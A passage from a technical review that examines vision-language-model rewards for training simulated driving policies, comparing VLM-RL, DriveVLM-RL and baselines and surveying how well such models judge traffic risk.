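The policy trained on the hand-written reward succeeded about twice as often as the policy trained on either VLM reward. Most of its lead came from Town 1, where it reached 30% of destinations and the other two reached 3% each. In the remaining towns, all three policies rarely reached their destinations, and their ranking varied by town.

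*DriveVLM-RL* had the slowest collisions in all four towns, from 1.59 km/h in Town 1 to 10.97 km/h in Town 3. This pattern is more convincing than the Town 2 figure because it recurred across towns. Huang and colleagues present it as a safety advantage that holds in new surroundings. That is fair about severity, but *DriveVLM-RL* collided more often than *VLM-RL* and reached its destination slightly less often.

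The extra road users alone can't easily explain *VLM-RL*'s fall from 86% to 7% in the same towns. About 70% of its drives in the re-test ended with neither an arrival nor a collision. Some cars may have got stuck behind a pedestrian or a slow cyclist, but many probably failed at basic route following.

The tests without other vehicles support the same conclusion. On empty Town 2 roads, every policy tested in the first study reached every destination. In the re-test, ChatScene-PPO reached 90%, *VLM-RL* 77% and *DriveVLM-RL* 70%. The two VLM-trained policies had no collisions on these roads in the re-test, so collisions did not cause their failures.

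The VLM rewards compare better in heavy traffic. With 40 cars instead of 20, *DriveVLM-RL* reached 33% of destinations with a 30% collision rate, *VLM-RL* reached 27% with a 50% collision rate, and ChatScene-PPO reached 20% with an 80% collision rate. In the first study's version of this test, *VLM-RL* led ChatScene-SAC by only 0.80 to 0.77, although its average collision speed was far lower, at 0.11 km/h against 2.71 km/h.

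### How much credit does the VLM deserve?

Neither CARLA study tests the same combined reward with the VLM score replaced by a constant, which would show directly whether the score improves driving. A stricter test would replace the score with a simple rule that lowers the target speed as the car ahead gets closer. Without such a test, an improvement over ChatScene or Revolve could come from the lane and heading terms, from multiplying them together, or from having a target speed at all.

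The closest substitute is the *VLM-RL* study's test of four CLIP sizes. The smallest model's scores were nearly flat, which would keep the target speed near a third of top speed. The policy trained with it drove more slowly than the largest model's policy but completed about as many routes and covered about as much distance. A nearly constant target speed may therefore be enough for a policy to learn much of the task.

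The intermediate model sizes showed no simple trend. One model produced the policy with the highest speed and the most collisions, and the next larger one produced a policy that drove at about 2 km/h. The quality of CLIP's judgement may still matter, because the window that converts scores into speeds may have suited only the largest model.

The clear-road-only policy might be another substitute for a run without a VLM, depending on the window. CLIP similarities between pictures of traffic and a sentence about roads are normally above zero, so with the published window, which ends at 0, the target would always be top speed and CLIP would contribute nothing. The success rate without a VLM would then be 0.75. But the same window would normally set the collision-only policy's target to zero, and that policy averaged 19.2 km/h. Huang and colleagues must have changed something for at least one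 of these runs, but they don't explain what.

Some results favour the VLM. In *DriveVLM-RL*, the success rate rose with the size of the model that describes the scene, from 0.43 with 2 billion parameters to 0.57 with 4 billion and 0.60 with 8 billion. The smallest and largest versions were each trained only once, so the trend is tentative. The gentler impacts also don't seem to come from slower driving overall, because *DriveVLM-RL* and *VLM-RL* averaged almost the same speed in the Town 2 test (14.5 and 14.4 km/h).

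*DriveVLM-RL* also uses a collision penalty that needs no VLM. Removing it lowered test success only from 0.57 to 0.50, so the penalty doesn't explain most of the result.

The simulator gives every policy in *DriveVLM-RL* the same error-free overhead map, so none of them has to find a pedestrian in a camera picture. This makes the task easier for every method without favouring one reward over another. But the simulator's record of where everything is could also be used to calculate the time to collision directly, as Ye and colleagues' text version does. A VLM reward should have to beat that calculation to be worth using.

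The inconsistent baselines are a larger problem. Chen-SAC had a success rate of 0.08 in car-only traffic and 0.50 after the researchers added 60 other road users. A harder task shouldn't raise the same reward's success rate sixfold, so something else in the set-up must have changed, and its effect was larger than most of the differences between rewards in either study.

The re-test also changed the baselines. It left out ChatScene-SAC and *LORD* with a speed reward, which had ranked third and fourth in the first study, but kept ChatScene-PPO, the weaker of the two ChatScene versions there. For Revolve, the researchers used the best reward function from the original paper instead of rerunning the search for their own traffic. Giving all methods the same network and training settings can also favour the method for which the team chose those settings.

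### Results from other systems

*Found-RL* comes from an overlapping team, so it isn't an independent check. Qu and colleagues report that a policy with millions of parameters drives nearly as well as VLMs with billions and makes about 500 decisions per second, which is useful for running it in a car. The result doesn't show what the CLIP reward contributed, because the system also trains the policy on actions that a VLM suggests.

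*DriveMind* comes from a different group and includes *VLM-RL* among its 14 baselines. It also trained for one million steps in Town 2 and used three seeds. Its policy averaged 19.4 km/h, completed 98% of routes and had a collision speed close to zero. Its success rate was over 4% higher than the baselines'. These results support the finding that combining CLIP scores with vehicle measurements can train a competent driver in Town 2. The lead in success rate is about as large as the spread between *VLM-RL*'s three runs in the first study, so it's weak evidence that *DriveMind*'s changing sentences work better than fixed ones.

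*DriveMind* also tested its reward on 10,000 real dash-cam pictures, converted into overhead maps, and compared the distribution of contrast scores with the distribution in CARLA. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the scores would have to move on average to turn one distribution into the other, was 0.028. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, was 0.105.

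These small differences show only that the scores cover a similar range, but the paper treats them as evidence that the reward transfers to real roads. Swapping scores between dangerous and safe scenes would leave both statistics unchanged.

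## How well do vision-language models judge traffic risk?

Testing whether a model rates dangerous scenes as worse than safe ones requires scenes whose danger is already known. Most tests from 2025 and 2026 examine generative VLMs rather than CLIP, and the results depend heavily on which part of the risk a model has to perceive.

### What there is to perceive

| Part of the risk | What the model has to work out | Does one picture show it? |
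|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far away the other road user is | Roughly, from size and position |
| Closing speed | How fast the gap is shrinking | No |
| Time to collision | How long until impact at the present speeds | No |
| Right of way | Who has to wait | Often, from lights, signs and markings |
| Intent | What someone is about to do | Partly, from posture or indicators |
| Hidden hazards | What might emerge from behind a parked van | Only by inference |

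Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, assuming that both cars keep their speed and direction. Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h, 20 metres behind another car. Its front camera could take the same picture in all three of these cases:

| Speed of the car ahead | Closing speed | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 0 m/s | Never |
| 40 km/h | 2.8 m/s | 7.2 s |
| 0 km/h | 13.9 m/s | 1.4 s |

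Brake lights may show that the car ahead is slowing, but not how quickly, and a broken-down car may have no lights on at all. A bird's-eye picture has the same limitation.

Two pictures are enough in principle, because a car looks larger as the gap closes. If it is w₁ pixels wide in one picture and w₂ pixels wide in another taken Δt seconds later, then at the second picture

time to collision = Δt × w₁ / (w₂ − w₁)

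The formula requires precise measurements. *VLM-RL* gives CLIP pictures of 224 × 224 pixels. In a picture that size from a camera with a 90-degree field of view, a stationary car 1.8 metres wide takes up about 10.1 pixels at 20 metres. Over the next tenth of a second it grows by about 0.75 pixels, so the formula gives 1.3 seconds. If the measured growth is half a pixel too small, the result is 4 seconds. Waiting longer between pictures makes the growth easier to measure but leaves less time to brake.

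### Verdicts on video

*SafeVL*, a safety evaluator built on a vision-language model, takes a driving video, writes out its reasoning and answers "safe" or "unsafe". Its developers trained it partly on invented unsafe variations of driving scenes, because real unsafe examples are scarce. It was right on 76% of real collision videos from Nexar, a dashcam company, without having trained on that collection. The paper calls this a 20% improvement over existing models, which would put them at 56% if it means percentage points or 63% if it means a relative gain. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the errors were crashes it called safe. Using SafeVL to screen an existing planner's paths in simulation cut collision rates by 8%.

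*VLM-AutoDrive* (Bhat, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed results for other models on Nexar videos. Each model had to classify clips of four to six seconds as showing a collision, a near-collision or normal driving, with 66 clips of each. The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall that the paper reports.

| Model | Dangerous clips called normal (of 132) | Normal clips called dangerous (of 66) |
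|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason1, before training on driving clips | 122 | 1 |
| Cosmos-Reason1, after training | 19 | 4 |
| NVILA, after training | 5 | 2 |

Before training on labelled clips, Cosmos-Reason1, an NVIDIA model for reasoning about the physical world, classified 61 of 66 collisions as normal driving. NVILA, a general video model, didn't identify any of the collisions either. Both improved greatly after training on tens of thousands of these clips, along with descriptions and questions about them. A VLM can therefore learn to recognize crashes, but a general one may not do so without such training.

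The improvement also depended on the frame rate. In a separate comparison, a model trained at one frame per second reached 41% accuracy and detected almost no near-collisions, many of which are visible for less than half a second. Accuracy was 66% at 15 frames per second and 76% at 30.

Even after further training, a VLM may judge traffic risk less accurately than a specialized model. *Beyond the Beep* (2026) compares the VLM Cosmos-Reason2-2B, further trained on 479,214 clips, with BADAS-2.0, a video model built to anticipate collisions. On 888 clips of unusual situations, the VLM had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.82, and BADAS-2.0 had 0.96.

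*Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL, the model family that *DriveVLM-RL* uses, on 1,709 samples in 88 categories of event. The 8-billion-parameter version, twice the size of the one in *DriveVLM-RL*, had an accuracy of 22% when the car carrying the camera hit a crossing pedestrian, 19% when a car ran a red light without a collision, 9% when one car hit another and 7% for near-misses. These figures don't show whether the model missed the danger or confused one kind of event with another, and such confusion would matter less for a reward.

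### Estimating distance and time

*NuRisk* (Gao, Piccinini and colleagues, 2025) tested models more directly on the quantities in the time-to-collision example. It gave them sequences of bird's-eye drawings, two per second, and asked them to rate the risk from each nearby road user from 0 (collision) to 5 (lowest risk). The correct answers came from a formula based on distance and time to collision. With drawings, models don't have to find objects in camera pictures, so the test mainly measures reasoning about space and time. Random guessing among the six levels would be right 17% of the time.

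| Model | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Drawings | 15% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Drawings and an explanation of the risk measures | 33% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | The same, plus positions, speeds and accelerations as text | 92% |
| InternVL3-8B | Drawings, best prompt | 21% |
| InternVL3-8B | Drawings and text, best prompt | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Drawings, best prompt | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on 50,000 samples | Drawings | 41% |

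Without the text, no untrained model scored above 33%. With the text, Gemini reached 91%, and adding more drawings raised its accuracy only to 92%. These scores reflect impressive arithmetic but are weak evidence of visual judgement, because the text supplies the quantities that the formula uses to calculate the answer.

The accuracies may understate how well some models judged individual road users. With one prompt, InternVL3-8B has an accuracy of 19% but an average error of only 0.33 levels. If 81% of its answers were wrong by at least one level, the average error would be at least 0.81. The two figures must therefore cover different sets of answers, perhaps because road users the model omitted count as errors in the accuracy figure.

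Training improved the Qwen model's estimates, but not enough for precise work. The trained model estimated the distance along the road to within half a metre in 34% of cases and the corresponding time to collision to within half a second in 27%. The commercial models scored zero on both measures.

### Seeing a pedestrian and recognizing a hazard

Judging right of way, intent and hidden hazards depends less on measurement than on understanding the situation. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six open models on yes-or-no questions about weather and junctions, with correct answers computed from existing annotations. At junctions, every model recognized what was in the picture better than it recognized hazards.

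| Model | Accuracy on what is visible | Accuracy on hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 82.1% | 34.0% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 78.3% | 38.1% |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 85.5% | 47.7% |
| LLaVA-OV 8B | 87.0% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 87.0% | 56.6% |
| InternVL3 8B | 86.7% | 80.9% |

Three of the six models did worse on hazards than the 50% expected from random guessing. InternVL3, a model of similar size, did much better. SmolVLM 2.2B is a larger model from the same family as SmolVLM-256M, which writes hazard descriptions in *DriveMind*.

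InternVL3 did far worse on hazards that had not yet developed. *BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested it and two other models on 500 road pictures from Bangladesh, including scenes where a bus blocks the view or a crowd stands at the roadside. All three models were 88% to 89% accurate at detecting whether a hazard was present, but always answering "yes" would have done as well, because 89% of the pictures contained one. They were only 2% to 12% accurate at classifying the risk as immediate or latent (one that might develop later), while always answering "latent" would have scored 81%. InternVL3 had the best overall accuracy on severity, 61%, but didn't recognize any of the 58 high-severity cases.

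The labels for timing and severity are partly a matter of opinion. Four students labelled the pictures, with one student per picture, and two members of the team then reviewed the whole set, so the paper has no measure of how often independent annotators would have agreed. InternVL3 found none of the severe cases, and uncertainty in the labels can't explain that result.

A model may also recognize the relevant object and still give the wrong verdict. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) examines this with general safety pictures rather than traffic. In 61 of the 78 cases where a model judged an unsafe picture safe, it had correctly answered the question about what the picture showed. The estimated probabilities of safety still ranked safe and unsafe inputs fairly well, with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.83 (0.5 is chance). This is somewhat encouraging for rewards, which can use a continuous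 score even when the cut-off between "safe" and "unsafe" is misplaced.

### Does the answer depend on the picture?

A correct answer is weak evidence of visual judgement if the model also gives it without the picture. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* with a test called DriveBench. They asked 12 models about driving scenes using clean pictures, pictures degraded in 15 ways, such as by fog, darkness or camera faults, and completely black pictures. The multiple-choice perception questions asked how an object was moving and had three possible answers.

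| | Clean picture | Black picture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3% | – |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |

GPT-4o did equally well without the images. This is partly because the questions name the camera and give the object's coordinates in the image, which are clues to how the object is likely to be moving. GPT-4o may still use images when it has them, but its 59% score isn't evidence of visual skill. Qwen2-VL 72B's large drop without images makes more sense, since a model shouldn't be able to answer without seeing the image. In *Drive-R1*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn of another shortcut in planning, where models seem to plan well by using the car's past motion without understanding the scene.

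Gangisetty and colleagues added artificial fog, rain or snow to clear scenes and counted how often models changed their answers. Moondream changed 13% of its answers and PaliGemma, the most responsive model, changed 39%. A higher rate isn't necessarily better, because fog should change the answer about headlights but not the answer about whether a traffic light is present. All six models were more accurate at night than on clear days, even though pictures taken on clear days are easier to read. Moondream's accuracy was 80% at night and 37% on clear days. The researchers suggest that precautions are usually the correct answer at night, so a model can do well by recommending them without examining the scene.

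### What CLIP misses

Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, tested CLIP as a hazard detector on about 200 dashcam videos of unusual hazards and a similar amount of normal driving. They subtracted a picture's similarity to a sentence such as "normal driving scene" from its similarity to a hazard sentence, which is the same kind of contrast that *VLM-RL* uses. They raised an alarm whenever the difference passed a threshold.

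With sentences describing seven kinds of hazard, the detector raised an alarm at some point in 96% of the hazard videos, but also in 66% of the normal ones. Requiring a general "hazard" sentence to agree with at least one specific sentence reduced these rates to 92% and 30%. The researchers chose the thresholds using the same hazard videos, so performance on new videos would probably be worse.

CLIP did best when the hazard filled the picture. The detector's overlap with the annotators (the time both marked as hazardous divided by the time either did) was 67% for low visibility, 23% for road debris and 4% for emergency scenes. Greer and colleagues suggest that small debris disappears when CLIP shrinks the picture, and that flashing lights are hard to recognize one frame at a time.

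The wording affected the scores about as much as the hazard did. For roadworks, the pair "road work ahead" and "a road with nothing unusual" had a combined score of 0.56. Replacing it with "construction zone" and "a clear lane with no hazard" cut the score to 0.31. The best threshold also varied with the sentences, from −0.9 to 5.8. CLIP multiplies similarities by about 100 to get these scores. Dividing by 100 and then halving, as *VLM-RL*'s formula does, would make the range about 0.033, slightly wider than the window *VLM-RL* uses to convert scores into speeds.

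Other weaknesses bear directly on driving:

- **Distance and counting.** Radford and colleagues reported in the original CLIP paper that it was weak at counting objects and could be close to random when classifying the distance to the nearest car.
- **Spatial relations.** CLIP's vector describes the scene as a whole and doesn't explicitly preserve where things are relative to each other. Greer and colleagues gave a path planner vectors from CLIP and DINOv2, another image model, and its average error over five seconds rose from 3.3 to 4.3 metres. They didn't separate the effects of the two models.
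- **Negation.** Gangisetty and colleagues cite earlier tests in which VLMs performed at or near chance on negated sentences. *VLM-RL*'s desirable sentence is "the road is clear with no car accidents". If CLIP gives little weight to "no", the sentence moves closer to the collision sentence and the contrast between them shrinks.

Later CLIP models have larger networks and more training data. Rocamonde and colleagues' humanoid learned to kneel only with the largest public CLIP model. Better training could also improve counting or negation. In Gangisetty and colleagues' weather test, five of six generative models were near or below chance on negated questions, but Qwen2.5-VL answered 73% correctly. More training on single pictures will not let a model measure speed from one picture.

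### Missed danger and imagined danger

In *VLM-RL*'s reward formula, a missed danger keeps the target speed high when the car should slow down. A false alarm lowers the target speed on a safe road, so the car gets a higher reward for crawling than for driving normally.

Some models tend to underrate danger, while others tend to overrate it. Cosmos-Reason1 missed danger in almost every dashcam clip before training. In *SafeGesture* (2026), a test of whether models understand what hand gestures mean for safety, GPT-4o identified 98% of gestures but judged safety correctly in 53% of cases. It underrated the danger in 20% of cases and overrated it in 3%. Qwen2.5-VL underrated it in 2% and overrated it in 33%.

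A vision-language model also appears to have overestimated danger in a study of road damage, *Pothole Risk Assessment with Geometrically Grounded Vision Language Models* (2026). The model rated 66% of scenes as high or critical risk from pictures alone, but only 42% when it also had measurements of the potholes. Shadows and puddles can look like deep holes in pictures. The measurements didn't simply make the model less cautious, however, because the number of critical ratings rose from 77 to 161. The study has no independent labels to show which ratings were right. Outside traffic, Choi, Lee and Song (2025), in *Better Safe Than Sorry?*, paired 100 pictures of emergencies with similar but harmless ones and found what they call an overreaction problem in the models they tested.

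InternVL3 8B's bias varied with the kind of scene, so shifting the scale to correct it for one kind could make its judgments of another worse. On weather questions, the model was right 86% of the time when the answer was "yes" and 67% when it was "no", so it agreed too readily. At junctions, the two figures were nearly equal, at 79% and 81%. In Bangladesh, it missed every high-severity case.

Because danger is rare, a model can raise more false alarms than its accuracy suggests. If 10 of 1,000 moments are dangerous and the model judges both dangerous and safe moments correctly 76% of the time, it will catch about 8 of the dangerous moments and raise about 238 false alarms. When these judgments are used as a reward, the false alarms affect many ordinary steps, and the missed dangers affect the few steps where good advice matters most.

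### Comparison with people, and with the models used as rewards

In DriveBench, people correctly answered 93% of the perception questions and 70% of those about the car's own behaviour, while the best models managed 60% and 37% with clean pictures. If anything, the choice of questions favoured GPT-4o, because the researchers prioritised scenes it could interpret. Damaged pictures reduced people's accuracy considerably but most models' accuracy only slightly. A small drop does not show that a model is robust if it answers equally well with black pictures.

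These totals don't show whether people and models fail on the same scenes. Xie and colleagues give some examples that people answer correctly and GPT-4o gets wrong, for instance by confusing an object's position in the picture with its direction of travel. A scene-by-scene comparison would be more useful for reward design. If a model failed mainly where people also disagree, its reward would have much the same problems as one based on human judgement, but if it failed on scenes that people find easy, its reward would add new errors.

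DriveBench's models date from 2024 or earlier, and it is unclear how much newer ones have improved. *DriveRX* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, using another language model to score the answers out of 100. Qwen2.5-VL 72B scored 38 on perception, up from 30 for its predecessor in the original study. But GPT-4o's score also rose, from 35 to 42, so most of the apparent progress could come from differences in the test set-up.

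Larger models did better in the same study, especially with damaged pictures. On planning questions, the 78-billion-parameter InternVL3 scored 82 with clean pictures and 78 with damaged ones, while the 8-billion-parameter version fell from 71 to 57. *Evaluation of Safety Cognition Capability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) likewise reports safety scores below 60 for open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. But after training on dashcam clips, the 8-billion-parameter NVILA was more accurate (84%) than the 33-billion-parameter version (80%).

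Results for more recent commercial models are mixed. In Sun and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 ranked reasonable and unreasonable driving no better than chance. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), a study of collisions between people and robots, found that the scores of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro varied widely with the camera view. Stronger models may already do better, but training rewards have mostly come from CLIP and from generative models with 4 billion parameters or fewer, because larger ones are too slow. A large model's score may also be a poor guide to a smaller one's. In Gao and colleagues' test, supplying positions and speeds as text raised Gemini's accuracy to 92%, but InternVL3-8B, still larger than most of the models used for rewards, reached only 39%.

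## Do the model's misjudgements reach the driving policy?

A misjudged scene affects the driving policy only if it changes the reward and the changed reward leads the policy to drive differently. For driving, plots of CLIP scores show the first step clearly. The best evidence for the second step comes from games and other simulated tasks, where agents learned less after researchers deliberately damaged a correct reward. Driving studies have mostly compared whole systems that differ in several ways at once. Their results suggest that misjudgements reach the policy, but don't show which ones do.

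### A model's error and a missing sentence

For *VLM-RL*, Huang and colleagues plotted CLIP's scores during three drives that went wrong.

| Event | Similarity to the clear-road sentence | Similarity to the collision sentence | Contrast score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end collision | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Side collision | Barely changes | Peaks | Dips |
| Car leaves the road | Falls | Falls | Nearly flat |

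In the rear-end collision, the score fell as intended while the car was still approaching the one ahead. In the side collision, CLIP failed to lower the similarity for the clear-road sentence when the cars hit each other, even though that sentence includes the words "no car accidents". The collision sentence compensated for this error, so the contrast score still dipped.

The reward fails differently when the car leaves the road, because neither sentence mentions this. No cars collide, so the image's similarity to the collision sentence correctly falls. Its similarity to the clear-road sentence also falls, and the two changes nearly cancel. Even a perfect model could produce the same flat score, so fixing the omission requires a new sentence or another term in the reward.

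The reward in *VLM-RL* also includes a centring factor that shrinks as the car drifts, and the episode ends when the car is 3 metres from the centre line, so the flat score probably does little harm. A reward based only on the collision sentence, like the one in *LORD*, would have risen as the car left the road.

Omitting pedestrians is more serious, because no factor in the combined reward measures how close they are. This problem couldn't have appeared in the first study, whose traffic contained only cars.

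The theorem that Huang and colleagues offer for the contrast doesn't rule out either kind of failure, because it assumes that CLIP's vectors are accurate. The proof shows only that training favours states with higher scores, whether or not the scores are right. By the same argument, if CLIP wrongly scores a dangerous scene above a safe one, training pushes the policy towards the dangerous scene. Even with accurate vectors, the theorem doesn't cover dangers that the sentences leave out.

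### Four sizes of CLIP

If misjudgements reach the policy, a vision-language model that judges more accurately should produce a policy that drives better. Huang and colleagues tested four sizes of CLIP. The largest was clearly the best at judging the side collision and the smallest barely responded to it, but the driving results did not follow this pattern as closely.

| CLIP model | Policy trained with it |
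|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 (86 million parameters) | About as many routes as with the largest model, but slower |
| ViT-L-14 | Fastest, with the most collisions |
| ViT-H-14 | Fewest collisions, but only about 2 km/h |
| ViT-bigG-14 (over 1 billion parameters) | Moderate collision rate, fast, many routes |

The paper concludes that the largest model gives the best balance. The last row supports this, but the rows above it don't show steady improvement with size.

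One likely reason is the fixed window that turns scores into target speeds. If a model's scores mostly fall below −0.03, the target is usually zero, which would produce a policy that crawls. If they mostly lie above 0, the target is usually top speed, and the policy would drive fast and crash often. The two middle policies behaved in these ways. If so, they failed because the window didn't suit their CLIP models, which may still have ranked the scenes well. Choosing a separate window for each model would test this.

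The side-collision plot may also exaggerate how much the largest model adds to training. The model's score dropped sharply between steps 30 and 50, while the cars were colliding. A training episode ends at the first contact, so it would include almost none of those steps. The policy would have to learn from the score in the seconds before a crash, when there is still time to brake.

### How a wrong reward changes what an agent learns

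The cleanest way to test the second step is to start with a correct reward and add known errors. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) did this for goal-reaching tasks by changing a fixed fraction of the rewards. Rewarding the agent when it had not reached the goal (a false positive) harmed learning much more than withholding the reward when it had (a false negative).

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, found the same asymmetry with agents that follow written instructions. In one test, they removed some of the rewards the agent should have received. In the other, they kept all the correct rewards and added a small one-off reward of 0.1 at places where the agent had done nothing useful. Adding false rewards reduced the final score more than removing correct ones.

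Real VLM rewards contained many errors of this kind. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, agents received reward for falling off cliffs. In Minigrid, a navigation task, an agent trained with PPO and no VLM scored 24.9, while agents with two different VLM rewards scored 12.4 and 19.4. The VLM rewards also lowered scores in Crafter, a survival game, from 16.8 to 9.4 and 10.8. These results are strong evidence that agents can perform worse with rewards from a VLM that misjudges their behaviour than with no VLM at all.

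In these tasks, the agent normally receives a reward only when it reaches a goal, so a small false reward along the way can distract it for a long time. *VLM-RL*, by contrast, rewards the driving policy at every step and uses a CLIP score to set a target speed. Missed dangers and false alarms therefore both move the highest reward to the wrong speed.

How much this matters depends on how often the model makes the same mistake. Suppose that 30 km/h is both the top speed and the correct target in a certain kind of scene, but that the model raises a false alarm on a share q of the frames and sets the target to 10 km/h. For a speed v between 10 and 30 km/h, the average speed-tracking reward is

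(1 − q) × [1 − (30 − v)/30] + q × [1 − (v − 10)/30]

Each extra km/h changes this average by (1 − 2q)/30. The change is positive as long as q is below one half, so driving at 30 km/h still gives the highest average.

| Share of false alarms | Average reward at 30 km/h | Average reward at 10 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.73 |

The same holds for missed dangers. If the model misses a danger in fewer than half of the scenes that look alike to the policy, slowing down still earns more reward on average. This reasoning leaves out crashes and the effect of speed on later scenes. Scattered errors also slow learning because they shrink the difference in average reward between good and bad speeds. Still, the reasoning helps explain how a policy could drive reasonably well even when the model's judgements are mediocre.

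The calculation also shows that errors matter most when they recur in scenes the policy can tell apart from others. The policy in *VLM-RL* takes an overhead map as input. If CLIP usually misjudges scenes with cyclists, and the map shows cyclists, the policy can learn the wrong speed for those scenes. This could happen even if CLIP judged 90% of all scenes correctly.

Driving planners can also learn from a grading model that makes mistakes. The one Chen and colleagues built was wrong about collisions on roughly one path in five, yet all three planners trained on its estimates improved overall.

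It's hard to link a particular grading error to a particular driving fault. The grading model was about equally accurate on collisions and on staying within the drivable area. Yet training the 2-billion-parameter planner with this grader left its collision score at 97.5 and raised its drivable-area score from 89.7 to 91.2. The drivable-area score had more room to improve. With the same grader, a third planner, DiffusionDriveV2, raised its collision score from 97.2 to 98.2.

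Chen and colleagues also measured models that hadn't been trained for grading. Their accuracy on collisions ranged from 29.6% to 64.2%. Training the same planner with feedback from each of these models would directly test how much a less accurate grader worsens the driving policy.

### Removing the penalty for hitting people

The retest of *VLM-RL* in mixed traffic comes closest to showing what an omission does. In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang and colleagues retrained three policies with no penalty for hitting a car or a vulnerable road user (a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist). Hitting a car ended the episode, but hitting a vulnerable road user didn't.

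With these changes, a policy has little reason to avoid pedestrians unless the rest of its reward gives it a reason. *VLM-RL* has only its two sentences about cars, while *DriveVLM-RL* adds Qwen3-VL's descriptions, which can mention pedestrians and cyclists. ChatScene-PPO uses a hand-written reward for smooth driving and no VLM. The values after ± are standard deviations over three training runs.

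| Reward | Collisions with vulnerable road users during training | Share of the last 100 episodes with such a collision | Share of episodes with a car collision | Distance per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VLM-RL* | 608 ± 35 | 34% | 17% | 1,024 m |
| ChatScene-PPO | 556 ± 11 | 33% | 81% | 1,390 m |
| *DriveVLM-RL* | 476 ± 176 | 27% | 23% | 865 m |

*VLM-RL*'s sentences mention cars but not vulnerable road users. The policy was good at avoiding cars but had the most collisions with vulnerable road users, as you would expect if the omission affected it. Huang and colleagues conclude that it did, and they attribute *DriveVLM-RL*'s fewer such collisions to its descriptions of risk.

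The ranking is uncertain, though. *DriveVLM-RL*'s three runs varied so much that at least one must have had about 578 collisions or more, which is more than any ChatScene-PPO run can have had, given how little those runs varied. The gap between *DriveVLM-RL* and *VLM-RL* is 131 collisions, with a standard error of about 103, so chance could easily account for it.

The comparison also depends on how far each policy drove. ChatScene-PPO's final policy drove at 15.5 km/h, about a third slower than the other two. If all three trained for the same number of steps at roughly their final speeds, ChatScene-PPO drove about a third less distance during training but had nearly as many collisions as *VLM-RL*, giving it the most collisions per kilometre of the three.

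But in the last 100 episodes, ChatScene-PPO drove the farthest per episode. Dividing the share of affected episodes by this distance gives 0.24 per kilometre for ChatScene-PPO, 0.32 for *DriveVLM-RL* and 0.33 for *VLM-RL*. Both adjustments are rough, but they rank different methods last, and the second almost removes *DriveVLM-RL*'s advantage over *VLM-RL*.

The car-collision rates can't be compared with the rates in the main experiment, which counted collisions with any road user and ended the episode after any collision. *VLM-RL*'s rate was 41% in the main experiment and 17% in this one, probably because collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists no longer count. The drop doesn't show that the policy became safer without a penalty.

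The low car-collision rates also don't show, as the paper suggests they do, that a policy can learn to avoid crashes through semantic understanding alone. In *VLM-RL* and *DriveVLM-RL*, the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so a policy that crashes and ends the episode loses all the reward it could still have earned. It therefore has a strong incentive to avoid other cars even when the explicit collision penalty is zero.

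The test drives support this caution. Without the penalty, *DriveVLM-RL* reached 50% of its destinations, compared with 57% in the main experiment. *VLM-RL* stayed at 40%, and ChatScene-PPO, which was trained without a VLM, rose from 40% to 47%. Doing well without the penalty therefore isn't evidence that a policy has learned to understand risk.

*DriveVLM-RL* had the gentlest impacts, at 0.69 km/h compared with 4.59 km/h for *VLM-RL*. But it collided in 20% of drives, compared with 13% for *VLM-RL*, which would be about six and four crashes in 30 drives. A better test of the omission would change only the collision sentence in *VLM-RL* to include pedestrians and cyclists. If the new policy hit fewer of them, the wording would probably be the cause.

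### What happens when the model describes every frame

Huang and colleagues also removed the gate from *DriveVLM-RL*, so that the larger model, Qwen3-VL, described every frame instead of only those with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar object in view. This made the driving policy much worse, so missed danger is not the only problem.

| | With the gate (average of three runs) | Without the gate (one run) |
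|---|---|---|
| Reached destination | 57% | 30% |
| Collided | 20% | 50% |
| Stuck or out of lane | 23% | 20% |
| Average speed | 14.5 km/h | 10.3 km/h |
| Collision speed | 1.75 km/h | 7.38 km/h |

The researchers give two reasons. The first is that the model may report hazards that aren't there on ordinary frames. The second is that describing every frame gives the labelling process more work, so rewards arrive later. The test changes both at once, so it can't separate their effects. Pausing the simulator until the labels were ready would remove the delay and leave only the false hazard reports.

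The paper's example of an imagined hazard is the description "A vehicle might suddenly appear," given for a clear road. The procedure in the paper's appendix accepts only exact matches to the ten stock descriptions. This sentence isn't one of them, so under that procedure it could not have entered the reward.

The list suggests a third reason. It has no description for a car, so Qwen3-VL may classify a car ahead as an obstacle, which can lower the target speed even if the car is at a safe distance. The gate keeps most of these frames from reaching Qwen3-VL. Some of the "imagined" danger may therefore come from the missing description rather than a hallucination.

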